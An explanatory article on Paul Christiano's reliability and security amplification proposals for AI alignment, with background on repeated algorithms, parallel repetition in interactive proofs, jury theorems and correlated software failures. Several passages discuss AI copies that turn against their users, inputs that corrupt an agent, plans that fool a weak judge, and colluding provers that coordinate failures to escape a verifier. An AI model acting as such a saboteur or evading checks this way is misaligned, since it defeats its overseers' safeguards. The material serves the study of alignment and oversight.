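# Reliability amplification and security amplification

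## What are reliability amplification and security amplification?

Reliability amplification and security amplification are two open problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their users want. In both, the goal is to combine many calls to an agent that its designers mostly trust into a system that deserves more trust than the agent does. Reliability amplification means turning an agent that occasionally fails by chance into a system that almost never fails. In security amplification, certain inputs can corrupt the agent, and the goal is a system for which such inputs are much harder to find. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed both problems in October 2016 as part of a larger plan for building capable AI out of weak, trusted pieces.

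In rough outline, the plan starts with a person who has an hour to answer a question and can put thousands of smaller questions to copies of a weak AI assistant. The person and the copies together are slow, but they should answer better than the assistant could alone. Christiano calls this step capability amplification. The next step, distillation, trains a new, fast model to reproduce what the slow combination does. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook section from a French AI safety centre, describes this as a small "student" model learning to mimic a large "teacher". The student becomes the assistant for the next round, and the cycle repeats. Distillation limits the computation each answer needs. Without it, if every answer took a thousand calls and each of those calls took a thousand of its own, three rounds of amplification would take a billion calls per answer.

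Christiano argues by induction that the end product would be safe. An agent is benign if it does not act against its user on any input, even if it is incompetent. If the overseer is benign and the training works, the trained model is benign. If the model is benign and the amplification step works, the combination is also benign and can oversee the next round. But no real agent is known to be benign in this strict sense. At best, an agent is benign with high probability or on most inputs, and small losses at each step can add up until the induction no longer guarantees anything. Reliability amplification and security amplification are meant to restore what is lost at each step.

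### Why combination alone makes things worse

Suppose an agent makes a bad decision 1% of the time, and a combined answer depends on ten of its decisions, any of which can ruin it. All ten are good with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so the combined answer fails 9.6% of the time, the figure CeSIA gives. The combined answer may be much smarter than a single decision, but it fails almost ten times as often.

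Now distil that combination, failure rate included, and use ten copies of the result in the next round. An answer then rests in effect on a hundred of the original decisions, and the failure rate is 63%. After a third round it is above 99.9%. In general, with *n* calls per round, *k* rounds and a starting failure rate ε, the final rate is

1 − (1 − ε)^(nᵏ),

which is close to nᵏε as long as that number is small. A better starting agent only buys time. An agent that fails once in a million decisions gets to a 63% failure rate in the sixth round if each round makes ten calls, and in the second round if each makes a thousand.

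The assumption that one bad decision ruins everything is too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, since a wrong date in one sub-answer may do no harm. But Christiano is concerned about a copy that turns against the user, which can choose its answer to cause damage further up the chain. The pessimistic calculation seems about right for that kind of failure.

### Random failures and input-triggered failures

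Christiano explains the difference between the two problems by imagining many copies of himself working on a task together. He expects each copy to be corrigible, meaning honest with the user, forthcoming with helpful information, willing to follow instructions, and content to leave the user in control. But on one day in a million, a copy might have an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. This failure is random, with the same small probability whatever the copy is looking at. If ten copies work together and their urges are independent, the chance that two or more have the urge on the same day is about 45 in a trillion, so on nearly every day when a copy fails, the other nine can outvote it.

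An agent can also have an input-triggered failure. Suppose someone has found an argument that would persuade Christiano to sabotage the project. If ten copies of him read it, all ten would become saboteurs, so a majority vote would not help. The input that causes such a failure is called an attack. In Christiano's setting, where agents talk over a text channel, an attack is any sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively.

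The two are easy to confuse. CeSIA introduce reliability amplification as a remedy for an AI that misbehaves occasionally, "especially when faced with rare or unusual inputs", and illustrate it with three instances of one language model that analyse the same patient's symptoms and vote on a diagnosis. The vote will help if the model misreads a given set of symptoms one time in fifty because it generates text with some randomness. But if the patient has symptoms that the model nearly always misreads, the three instances will agree on the wrong diagnosis and the doctor will have more confidence in it. On Christiano's definitions, the second case belongs to security amplification, even though there is no attacker.

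A reader of the reliability proposal reasonably asked where random failures would come from. The reader argued that if an agent turns on its user, something in the input must have triggered it, so an agent that sees only inputs too simple to trigger anything should not fail at all. Failure that is independent of the input is an idealisation, and actual failures presumably lie somewhere between random ones and ones triggered by the input. The idealisation is still useful because it identifies the part of the problem that voting could solve.

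### The definitions

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent maps what it observes to what it does. Christiano states reliability amplification for a distribution A over policies, which one can picture as an urn from which each new copy of the agent comes. To say that A is ε-close to benign means that some distribution made up only of benign policies lies within total variation distance ε of A. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes:

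d(A, B) = max over sets S of |A(S) − B(S)|.

In other words, a policy drawn from the urn is benign with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε. The problem is to take a distribution A that is ε-close to benign, for some small ε, and use it to implement a new distribution A⁺ that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, with δ much smaller than ε.

To "implement" A⁺, the builder may use any number of copies of A and any other available resources, and A⁺ may take something like a day to do a job that A does in a second. A⁺ must be "of similar capability" because a system that refuses every request would be perfectly benign but useless.

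The definition also requires a benign policy to be benign on *all* inputs. An agent might behave well except on one strange input, where every copy of it turns against its user. It may fail on fewer than one in a trillion random inputs. But every policy in the urn has the flaw, so A is at distance 1 from benign, the maximum, and reliability amplification has no benign policies to draw on. Christiano chose this boundary deliberately. When a reader objected that three identical agents cannot usefully check one another, he agreed and said that security amplification was meant to handle failures that depend on the input.

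Given an implementation of a policy A, security amplification aims to implement a significantly more secure policy A⁺, under the same generous reading of "implement". A policy's security is the difficulty of finding an input on which it behaves badly, which loosely means failing to do even roughly what its users want. Christiano admits that the notion is slippery and that a real application might need its own definition.

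The danger from bad inputs depends on how much work an adversary has to do to find one. If that work is exponentially large, nobody will meet a bad input in practice. Christiano could instead have measured the share of bad inputs among random ones, which is easier to define but a poor guide to danger. Suppose an agent goes wrong on exactly one string of twenty letters. That is one string in about 2 × 10²⁸, so random testing would never find it, yet anyone who has learned the string can type it in a few seconds. In a comment from shortly before the proposals appeared, Christiano made the same point in terms of distributions, saying that the agent should do well, with high probability, on any distribution of inputs that is easy enough to sample from.

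"Significantly more secure" also means that each round of amplification should multiply the difficulty of an attack, not just add a fixed amount of work. Doubling the attacker's work each round makes an attack about a million times harder after twenty rounds, while adding the original amount of work each round makes it only 21 times harder. Difficulty is not a single number (an attack can be hard to think of but easy to carry out, for instance), so Christiano asks only that *some* reasonable notion of difficulty grow this way. The comparable requirement for capability amplification is stricter, because the builder has to show that capability can grow in every direction.

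Both problems assume an initial agent that already works fairly well. Christiano does not expect any procedure of this kind to fix an agent that often fails by chance or fails on a good fraction of random inputs. He thinks careful humans work well enough to start from.

### What the two were meant to make possible

Reliability amplification is meant to keep the failure rate from growing out of control over many rounds of amplification and distillation. Christiano considered it completely necessary wherever distillation works by imitation, because an imitator also copies the teacher's failures. An alternative is a capability amplification step that never lowers reliability, but that step would have to solve both problems at once, so he preferred to split them.

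The need for reliability amplification is weaker when distillation uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose actions that earn high reward, here the overseer's approval. If the overseer goes wrong 1% of the time, this shifts an action's expected reward by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that maximises expected reward will therefore still avoid actions that the overseer would rate as terrible when it is working correctly. This gives only partial protection against random failure, because real training never maximises reward exactly, and the next round of combination multiplies any small chance of a bad decision that remains.

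Christiano had larger hopes for security amplification. Human judgment fails on many inputs because of trickery, threats, interface bugs, or strangeness, and a model that imitates humans well will fail on the same inputs. He proposed training a model to imitate a human, amplifying its security, training a new model on the result, and repeating, so that each round removes some of the weaknesses inherited from the human. The models don't need to get smarter in the process.

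The benefit he stressed most concerns search. A powerful way to solve a hard problem is to generate a huge number of candidate plans and keep the one a judge rates highest. The judge can be quite weak, because recognising a good plan is often easier than producing one. But a large search can also find plans that fool the judge, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose one plan in a billion fools the judge into giving it an extremely high rating. A search over ten billion plans will then contain about ten such plans, and one of them will probably win. A weak, aligned agent can safely judge a large search only if the inputs that fool it are too rare or too hard to reach for the search to find. Security amplification was meant to produce such judges.

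Neither procedure can remove every source of failure. Distillation is itself a learning process, so it can introduce vulnerabilities that the human overseer didn't have, and a given kind of model may be unable to represent a fully secure policy, however good its teacher. Christiano therefore hoped, at best, for a policy as secure as the learning algorithm that produced it. Reliability is similarly limited by the reliability of the human and of the training. Security amplification also doesn't remove the need to solve what he calls informed oversight, the problem of letting an overseer understand the model it is training well enough to judge it. Distillation depends on solving that problem, and without distillation each further round of security amplification would multiply the resources needed.

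He expected the two problems to need different methods. He proposed amplifying reliability by having three copies of an agent debate and vote, and amplifying security through meta-execution, in which copies answer a question by passing short messages so that no copy sees the whole input. Meta-execution was also his preferred method of capability amplification, so he considered capability and security amplification nearly the same problem, and reliability amplification a separate one.

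### History of the proposals

Reliability amplification and security amplification grew out of ALBA, Christiano's earlier scheme for training an aligned reinforcement learner. In the discussion around ALBA, he was already using the term "robustness amplification" for what became security amplification. He published the reliability proposal on 20 October 2016 and the security proposal six days later. ALBA's code was on GitHub by then, and he added the three-agent vote to it. This let him move one issue from his list of things that will fail to his list of things that need improvement. He wrote the code to make the scheme precise, using mocked-up functions in place of powerful AI. In *alba*, the introduction to that code, Christiano called the system theoretical and said that it had "a number of deal-breaking problems". In slides, Christiano (2017) described the aim as producing aligned versions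 of whatever AI systems actually work, so that nobody has an incentive to skimp on alignment.

A later post on universality (whether simple enough pieces can still add up to arbitrarily capable reasoning) contains the most developed defence of security amplification, including a tentative measure of how complex an attack must be. Christiano also ran a contest for objections to his approach, *Prize for probable problems*. Wei Dai won $5,000 for a post and surrounding discussion on how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces, and a commenter, eric_langlois, won $3,000 for an intuition pump suggesting that security amplification is harder than it looks. In early 2019 the two October proposals reappeared on the Alignment Forum in the sequence on iterated amplification. In a note added to the security proposal there, Christiano says he still finds the basic approach plausible, but that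 it is now clear meta-execution cannot work on its own.

After that, there was less discussion. A commenter who later searched the forum LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" found one passing reference to either in three years, and asked whether people had stopped thinking the problem was important or had run out of ideas. Another commenter replied that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of many well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy would not necessarily behave well.

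## Why does repetition make an unreliable algorithm reliable?

Computer scientists solved the simplest version of the reliability problem long ago. Many algorithms make random choices as they run, and an unlucky choice sometimes leads to a wrong answer. If the algorithm is right often enough, its user can make errors as rare as needed by running it several times and taking the majority answer. Christiano hopes that something similar works on agents, so the exact assumptions behind this method matter.

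### From three votes to a general bound

Suppose an algorithm answers a yes-or-no question and errs with probability ε, and one run's error has no bearing on another's. Run it three times and take the majority. The majority is wrong if exactly two runs err or if all three do. There are three ways to pick the two that err, each with probability ε²(1 − ε), and all three err with probability ε³. The vote therefore fails with probability

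3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

A majority vote of three reduces an error rate of 1% to 0.0298%, or about one failure in 3,400. The earlier answer that rested on ten decisions and failed 9.6% of the time would fail only 0.3% of the time if each decision were made by such a vote. Voting helps most when errors are already rare, because it roughly squares the error rate, so one in a million becomes three in a trillion. Voting has no effect at ε = 1/2, and above that it increases the error rate, for example from 60% to 64.8%.

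For more runs, the textbook assumption is that the algorithm is right with probability at least 2/3 on every input. (Problems that an algorithm can solve this way in a reasonable time make up a class called BPP.) Take *k* runs, and consider one particular pattern of right and wrong runs in which at least half are wrong. In the worst case a wrong run has probability 1/3 and a right one 2/3, so the likeliest such pattern has half of each, and its probability is (1/3 × 2/3)^(k/2), or (2/9)^(k/2). There are at most 2^k patterns altogether. The chance that at least half of the runs are wrong is therefore at most

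2^k × (2/9)^(k/2) = (8/9)^(k/2) ≤ exp(−k/18),

where the last step uses the fact that 1 − x is never more than exp(−x).

Setting exp(−*k*/18) equal to 10⁻⁹ gives *k* ≈ 373, so about 373 runs bring the error down to one in a billion. Reducing it by another factor of a thousand takes only about 124 more runs. For an algorithm that is right with probability 1/2 + γ, the same argument gives exp(−2γ²*k*), a case of the Chernoff or Hoeffding bound. Any fixed advantage over a coin toss is enough in principle, but small advantages require many runs. An algorithm that is right 51% of the time needs about 104,000 runs to reach an error of one in a billion.

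Some algorithms can err in only one direction, and these don't need a majority. The Miller–Rabin test, which programs use to find large primes for cryptography, looks for evidence that a number is composite (not prime). Each run picks a random number, called a base, and does a short calculation with it. Evidence of compositeness is conclusive, so one run that finds it is enough, however many other runs find nothing. A run that finds nothing may have missed a composite because of an unlucky choice of base. *Four primality testing algorithms* (2008) explains that repeating the test with different random choices can make the chance of missing a composite as small as the user wants.

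A composite number passes one run of the primality test with probability below 1/4, so it passes fifteen independent runs with probability below one in a billion. A majority vote among runs that are each right three times in four would need about 166 runs to be as reliable. When error is one-sided, a single detection is enough, so repetition works even if each run usually misses composites. If each run caught a composite only one time in ten, a majority vote would almost always miss it, but 197 runs would all miss it less than one time in a billion.

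Groups of agents generally can't use this shortcut. A copy that accuses another of betraying the user doesn't supply proof, and a bad copy can accuse a good one.

### What the calculation assumes

These numbers hold only if every run uses fresh, independent randomness, the algorithm does better than chance on every input, there is one correct answer, and the answers are counted without error.

If a program reuses its random choices, its runs are not independent, and the thousandth repeats the first. A fixed list of different choices is safer, but only until someone builds an input that makes every choice on the list fail. *Ours go to 211* (2026) describes composite numbers that pass a close relative of the Miller–Rabin test for 47 different prime bases. Repeated Miller–Rabin runs would expose those composites almost at once if the bases were drawn at random after the number was chosen. Independence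 also fails, though less completely, when voters share a source of error, as copies of one trained model may.

The advantage over chance has to hold on each input separately, and a good average is no substitute. Suppose an algorithm is right 99% of the time on most inputs but only 40% of the time on one awkward input. On that input, a majority of 373 runs will be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. *From Worst to Average Case to Incremental Search Bounds* (2024) makes the corresponding distinction for primality tests. Most randomly chosen composites are easier to catch than the worst ones, but an adversary who supplies the numbers for a cryptographic protocol can deliberately supply the worst ones. Miller–Rabin is safe against this because its 1/4 bound covers every composite. (For some problems, an algorithm can avoid a bad input by asking about random disguises of it instead.)

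Majority voting works only if the correct runs give the same answer. An algorithm that looks for any good route across a city may find a different one each time, so three successful runs can produce three answers with one vote each. When the answer is a number that only has to be roughly right, the median can replace the majority, because it is far too high or far too low only if at least half of the runs are off in the same direction. This is harder to apply to essays or plans, which have no obvious median.

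Repetition also depends on counting the results correctly, and at extreme levels of reliability the counting becomes the step most likely to fail. In theory, 64 runs of the Miller–Rabin primality test have an error probability below 2⁻¹²⁸, but *Too good to be true* (2016) points out that a cosmic ray is much more likely than that to flip a bit in the program and make it accept composite numbers as prime.

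### One random string for every input

The computer scientist Leonard Adleman proved that, with enough repetition, an algorithm can do without fresh randomness.

With enough repetition, at least one string of random choices gives the right answer on every input of length *n* bits. By the bound above, about 12.5*n* runs bring the probability of error on each input below 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs of this length, so a string of random choices for all the runs gives a wrong answer on fewer than 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1 of them on average. Each string gives a whole number of wrong answers, so at least one string must give none.

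The proof shows that a good string exists but not how to find it, though people have found one for primality testing. Thirty-two rounds of Miller–Rabin bring the error on each 64-bit number below 2⁻⁶⁴, so Adleman's argument guarantees that some fixed set of choices for 32 rounds gives the right answer for all of them. The first twelve primes are enough as bases, according to *Bridging Number-Theoretic Primality Testing And Algorithmic Optimization* (2026). The guarantee covers only numbers up to 64 bits, and an adversary who may submit longer ones can look for a composite that passes the test for every base on the list.

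In Christiano's terms, fixing the random string turns the algorithm into a single deterministic policy, so each column of the table is a policy in the urn. If the chance of failure is small enough on every input of a given length, at least one policy in the urn succeeds on all of them. The bound must hold for every input, because if the algorithm always errs on even one, every policy in the urn fails on that input.

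### When the errors come from an adversary

The errors discussed so far happened by chance. A copy that has turned against its user would choose its errors, and there is a large body of theory about using repetition against such opponents.

In an interactive proof, a verifier asks random questions of a prover, which may be trying to get a false claim accepted. The protocol's soundness error is a cheating prover's maximum probability of success. To reduce it, the verifier can run the protocol several times and accept only if every run succeeds. If the runs are sequential, their errors multiply, so an error of 1/2 becomes 1/1,024 after ten runs. But ten sequential runs take ten times as many rounds of messages, so designers prefer parallel repetition, in which the verifier conducts all the runs at once.

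When a protocol is repeated in parallel, a prover's answer in one run can depend on the verifier's messages in another. Haitner (2009), in *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument*, gives the example of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A bot that can guess one puzzle with probability 1/36 would have a 1 in 46,656 chance of guessing three if its guesses were independent. But it sees all three puzzles on the page before answering any, so its guesses may not be independent.

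This freedom does not help a single prover with unlimited computing power. Each run's verifier decides from its own exchange alone, and the verifiers' random choices are independent, so the chance that they all accept is a product with one factor per run. The prover maximizes this product by maximizing each factor, which it can do without looking at the other runs. The soundness error of such proofs therefore falls exponentially under parallel repetition, a standard result that *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* (2025) recounts.

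### Two provers can line up their failures

Raz's *Parallel Repetition of Two Prover Games* describes the usual model with two provers. A verifier draws a pair of questions at random and sends one to each prover. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions arrive, and they win if the verifier accepts their pair of answers. The game's value, *v*, is their highest possible probability of winning. In some games, the provers can win all *n* parallel copies with probability greater than *v*ⁿ, contrary to an early conjecture, as Holenstein (2009) recalls in *Parallel repetition*.

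The computer scientist Uriel Feige found a simple counterexample. The verifier sends a random bit to Alice and another to Bob. Each must reply with a player's name and a bit, and they win if their replies are identical and correctly state the bit that the named player received. Whichever player they name, the other has to guess that player's bit without having seen it, so they can't win more than half the time.

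Now let them play two copies at once. Alice receives bits X₁ and X₂, and Bob receives Y₁ and Y₂. *A Survey of Parallel Repetition and Projection Games* gives a strategy for them:

- In the first copy, both name Alice. Alice gives her bit X₁, and Bob, who has to guess it, gives Y₂.
- In the second copy, both name Bob. Bob gives his bit Y₂, and Alice, who has to guess it, gives X₁.

Both guesses are right if X₁ = Y₂, and both are wrong otherwise. Alice and Bob therefore win both copies with probability 1/2, whereas the probability would be 1/4 if their wins were independent. Their chance of winning each copy is still 1/2, the same as in a single game, but they make their failures coincide by using a question from one copy to choose an answer in the other. They can do this even though the verifier chooses the questions for the two copies independently.

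Such tricks can't hold out forever. Raz's parallel repetition theorem says that if a game's value is at most 1 − ε, with ε no more than 1/2, then the value of *n* parallel copies is at most

(1 − ε^c)^(Ω(n/s)),

where *s* measures the length of the answers, *c* is a constant, and Ω hides a constant factor. The decay is exponential, but the guaranteed rate can be very slow. In Raz's original proof *c* was 32. For a game with value 0.9, that leaves a base of 1 − 10⁻³², where independence would give 0.9. Holenstein later reduced *c* to 3, which makes the base 0.999. For projection games, in which the second prover's answer leaves the first with only one acceptable reply, Rao (2008), in *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound*, got *c* down to 2 and removed the dependence on answer length.

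The exponent 2 is the best possible for projection games in general, as Raz showed with the odd cycle game. In this game, two provers claim that they can colour a ring of *m* nodes with two colours so that neighbours always differ, which is impossible because *m* is odd. The verifier asks both provers about the same node, or about two neighbouring ones, and catches them with a probability of order 1/*m*. Raz reports that when the game is repeated in parallel, the provers can limit the growth of this probability to the square root of the number of copies. A hundred copies then make detection only roughly ten times likelier, rather than the roughly hundred times one would expect while the total stays small.

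*An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems* (2025) calls games with three or more players "much more poorly understood", and *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics* (2025) describes the general bounds as weak. There has been progress on special cases, such as games in which the verifier checks only the sum of the answers. For these, Braverman and Minzer (2026) proved in *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* that the chance of winning every repetition decays exponentially, for any number of players. Still, a designer who tests possibly hostile copies of an agent by giving them many questions in parallel can't assume that their chances of escaping detection multiply.

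### Protocols for which repetition does nothing

Parallel repetition can also fail against a single prover if the protocol's security depends on the prover's limited computing power. Cryptographers call such protocols arguments, or computationally sound proofs. In *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?*, Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor constructed four-round protocols of this kind whose error doesn't fall at all under parallel repetition. They observed that people seemed to have assumed repetition would work for these protocols too.

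Haitner explains their construction with locked safes, which stand for encrypted commitments. The verifier locks a random bit in a safe and sends it to the prover. The prover has to send back a different safe containing its own bit. Both sides then open their safes, the verifier first, and the verifier accepts if the bits match. A cheating prover can't look into the verifier's safe and isn't allowed to return the same one, so it succeeds half the time.

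With two copies in parallel, the prover receives a safe from each of two verifiers and sends each one the other's safe. When the verifiers open their safes, the prover learns how to open the ones it passed on, without having to guess. Both verifiers accept if their bits are equal, so the error is still 1/2.

The same idea extends to any fixed number of copies, but the original construction needs a new, longer protocol for each number. *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited* (Pietrzak and Wikström, 2010) gives a single eight-round protocol whose error stays above a constant for any polynomial number of parallel copies.

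The failures with two provers and with arguments have the same mathematical cause. To prove that repetition works, one shows how to turn a cheater that beats many copies into a cheater that beats a single copy. The new cheater plays one real copy and has to simulate the rest in a way consistent with winning. *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (2021) attributes the difficulty to this simulation. In an argument, the prover may lack the computing power for it, and in a two-prover game, the provers can't coordinate it because they can't communicate.

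Haitner shows that parallel repetition can reduce the error of any argument as far as the designer likes if the verifier is modified. In each round, the modified verifier has a small chance of stopping early and accepting without further checks. This makes a single run slightly easier to cheat, but it also makes the verifier less predictable, so the prover can no longer rely on one copy to supply its answers in another. In the example with two safes, the chance of fooling both verifiers drops from 1/2 to 9/32. *Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments* (2026) instead uses a protocol modified with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, and proves that repetition then works even against provers with quantum computers. Its results also cover threshold rules, under which the verifier accepts if enough of the runs succeed, much as in a vote.

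## What happens to a majority vote when the voters share errors?

A majority vote removes errors only if the voters make different ones. Copies of one agent usually see the same input and have the same training, so when one copy is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. Theorists of juries and elections have worked out how shared errors affect a vote, and software engineers and AI researchers have measured how common these errors are.

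### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more likely to be right than its members. His jury theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that the votes are independent, so whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. It also assumes that the voters are competent, meaning that each is right with the same probability *p* > 1/2. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority of an odd number of voters is right increases with the number of voters and approaches 1.

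For *N* voters, that chance is

P(N) = the sum, over every k greater than N/2, of C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(N−k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *N*. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right with probability about 0.75 and a majority of 101 with probability about 0.98. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a large jury settles near 60%, which is safely above half.

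As with repeated runs of an algorithm, voting makes errors more common if *p* is below 1/2. When each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 is right with probability about 0.25, and a majority vote of 101 with probability about 0.02.

Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that even when voters differ in competence, a very large jury is almost surely right if its average competence stays above 1/2, and almost surely wrong if it stays below. This rule can fail in a small group. They give the example of three voters who are right 80% of the time and two who are always wrong. The average competence is 0.48, yet the majority is right with probability 0.512, the chance that all three of the good voters are right. When competence is unequal, adding voters can also make the majority less reliable. If two people who are right 60% of the time join an expert who is right 90% of the time, the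 majority of the three is right only 79% of the time.

### How many votes a correlated vote is worth

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but it doesn't make their votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters usually share evidence, concepts and circumstances, and that these common causes make their errors correlated. If a witness lies convincingly, twelve jurors who have never spoken to each other may all reach the wrong verdict.

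One way to measure the damage is by the correlation ρ between two voters' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters are always right or wrong together. The share of wrong votes among *N* independent voters has a variance of σ²/N, where σ² is the variance for one voter. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. *N* correlated votes therefore have the same variance as a smaller number of independent ones, which is

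N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives the example of eight attempts by a language model at the same problem. If the correlation ρ between attempts is 0.3, the eight count as 2.6 independent votes. A hundred attempts would count as 3.3, and no number of attempts could count as more than 1/ρ, which is about the same.

This describes how much the share of wrong votes varies, and it is a useful warning against trusting large numbers of votes. It doesn't determine how often the majority is right, because that depends on how often more than half the votes are wrong, which the variance alone doesn't settle.

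### Why hard questions set the ceiling

A second account starts from the questions. Suppose that some questions are harder than others, and that once the question is fixed, the voters err independently. Condorcet's theorem then applies to each question separately, so an unlimited jury is right on exactly the share of questions where each voter is more likely right than wrong. (Questions on which the voters are evenly split add half their share.)

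Two juries with the same correlation can have very different ceilings. In both juries below, each voter errs on 10% of questions overall.

- In Jury A, the voters never err on three quarters of the questions and err 40% of the time on the rest.
- In Jury B, they err 5% of the time on twelve questions out of thirteen and 70% of the time on the thirteenth.

Under this account, the correlation between two voters' errors equals the variance of the error rate from question to question, divided by *p*(1 − *p*). For both juries that is 0.03/0.09, or 1/3. The formula for effective votes therefore gives an unlimited number of voters the weight of three in either case, although the two juries' majorities behave quite differently.

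| Voters | Jury A's majority errs | Jury B's majority errs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 6.5% |
| 11 | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| 101 | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 7.7% |

Jury A's voters aren't usually wrong on any question, so enough votes can remove all of its errors. Jury B's error rate can't fall below one in thirteen in the long run, and it is slightly higher with eleven voters than with five. A majority of three independent voters, each with a 10% error rate, would be wrong 2.8% of the time, but neither jury's error rate settles at that level.

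Kaniovski (2008) proved related results for juries whose members are equally competent. For some families of distributions, correlation does not change how often the majority is right. Under another solution to the problem of combining votes, adding voters to a positively correlated jury can make it less accurate up to a certain size and more accurate after that.

Christiano's two kinds of failure are the extreme cases. Random failures are uncorrelated, so adding copies can bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, but failures triggered by particular inputs set a minimum error rate that adding copies cannot lower.

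### A floor of 3.5%

Real questions don't come in two neat grades of difficulty. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a model in which difficulty varies smoothly. Each question has a hidden ease *U*, which is the same for every voter and follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Voter *j* gets a score on the question of

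Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ,

where ξⱼ is the voter's own random noise, also standard normal. The voter errs if the score falls below a threshold. A standard normal variable is below −1.28 one time in ten, so a threshold of −1.28 gives an error rate of 10%.

Now fix a question. The noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so a voter is more likely wrong than right exactly when √ρ × U is below −1.28. With ρ = 0.5, this means that *U* is below −1.28/0.707, or −1.81. About 3.5% of questions are that hard, and an unlimited jury gets all of them wrong. For an individual error rate ε, the floor is

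Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The floor depends heavily on ρ. With an individual error rate of 10%, it is 0.2% for ρ = 0.2 and 7.6% for ρ = 0.8. Turkmen and colleagues derive it for the best possible rule for combining the votes, so a cleverer rule than the majority can't get below it in this model.

Here ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, not between errors. When each voter has an error rate of 10%, a hidden correlation of 0.5 produces a correlation of only about 0.25 between errors. Anyone who compares figures from different papers, or puts one into the formula for effective votes, has to check which correlation it is.

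### Repairs of the theorem

Philosophers and economists have looked for versions of Condorcet's theorem whose premises real voters could satisfy. Kaniovski recounts that in 1992 Krishna Ladha showed that both of Condorcet's conclusions can still hold if the average correlation between voters stays below a certain bound. In 1993 Ladha studied interchangeable voters, where swapping any two leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

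Copies of one agent can reasonably be treated as interchangeable, since nothing distinguishes one from another. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an unlimited supply of interchangeable voters behaves as if chance first picked an error rate and the voters then erred independently at that rate. The account based on difficulty can therefore describe any pattern of correlation among interchangeable voters, and the ceiling always depends on how often the error rate is above 1/2.

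Another common repair keeps Condorcet's optimistic conclusion by applying his premises to each set of circumstances separately. Once the evidence and other common causes are fixed, the votes must be independent, and every voter must be more likely right than wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these two premises are hard to satisfy together. The votes are independent only if the description of the circumstances includes every common cause, but a description that detailed also picks out cases with forged documents or lying witnesses, in which the voters are usually wrong. With a vaguer description, voters are plausibly competent in every case, but their votes are no longer independent.

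Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann resolve the dilemma by giving up the claim that a very large jury is infallible. They keep the detailed description and require only that voters tend to be competent. This means that a voter's chance of being right must be 70% at least as often as it is 30%, 60% at least as often as it is 40%, and so on for every pair that adds up to 100%. A larger jury is then never worse than a smaller one, but as the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the evidence favours the truth, plus half the share in which it favours neither side.

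Suppose voters have a 70% chance of being right on nine questions out of ten and a 30% chance on the tenth. One voter is right 66% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 84% of the time, and the majority's accuracy approaches 90% as the jury grows. Adding voters can't raise accuracy above 90%, so the jury would need better evidence to do better. Jury B violates the requirement and can get worse as it grows, because its voters sometimes have a 30% chance of being right but never a 70% chance.

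### Programs written by different people

Software engineers had to consider early on how much error voters share in practice, because of N-version programming. In this method, several people write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority of the outputs. Its promised reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the outputs with those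 of a heavily tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some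 parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistakes.

Their counts also let us estimate how much voting would have reduced failures. The average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. In an average group of three programs, two or more failed together on about 37 tests, compared with about one if the programs had failed independently at the same rates. A vote of three would thus have cut failures roughly 19-fold, far short of the 600-fold reduction that independence would have given. A vote of all 27 would have been right every time, because no more than eight ever failed at once.

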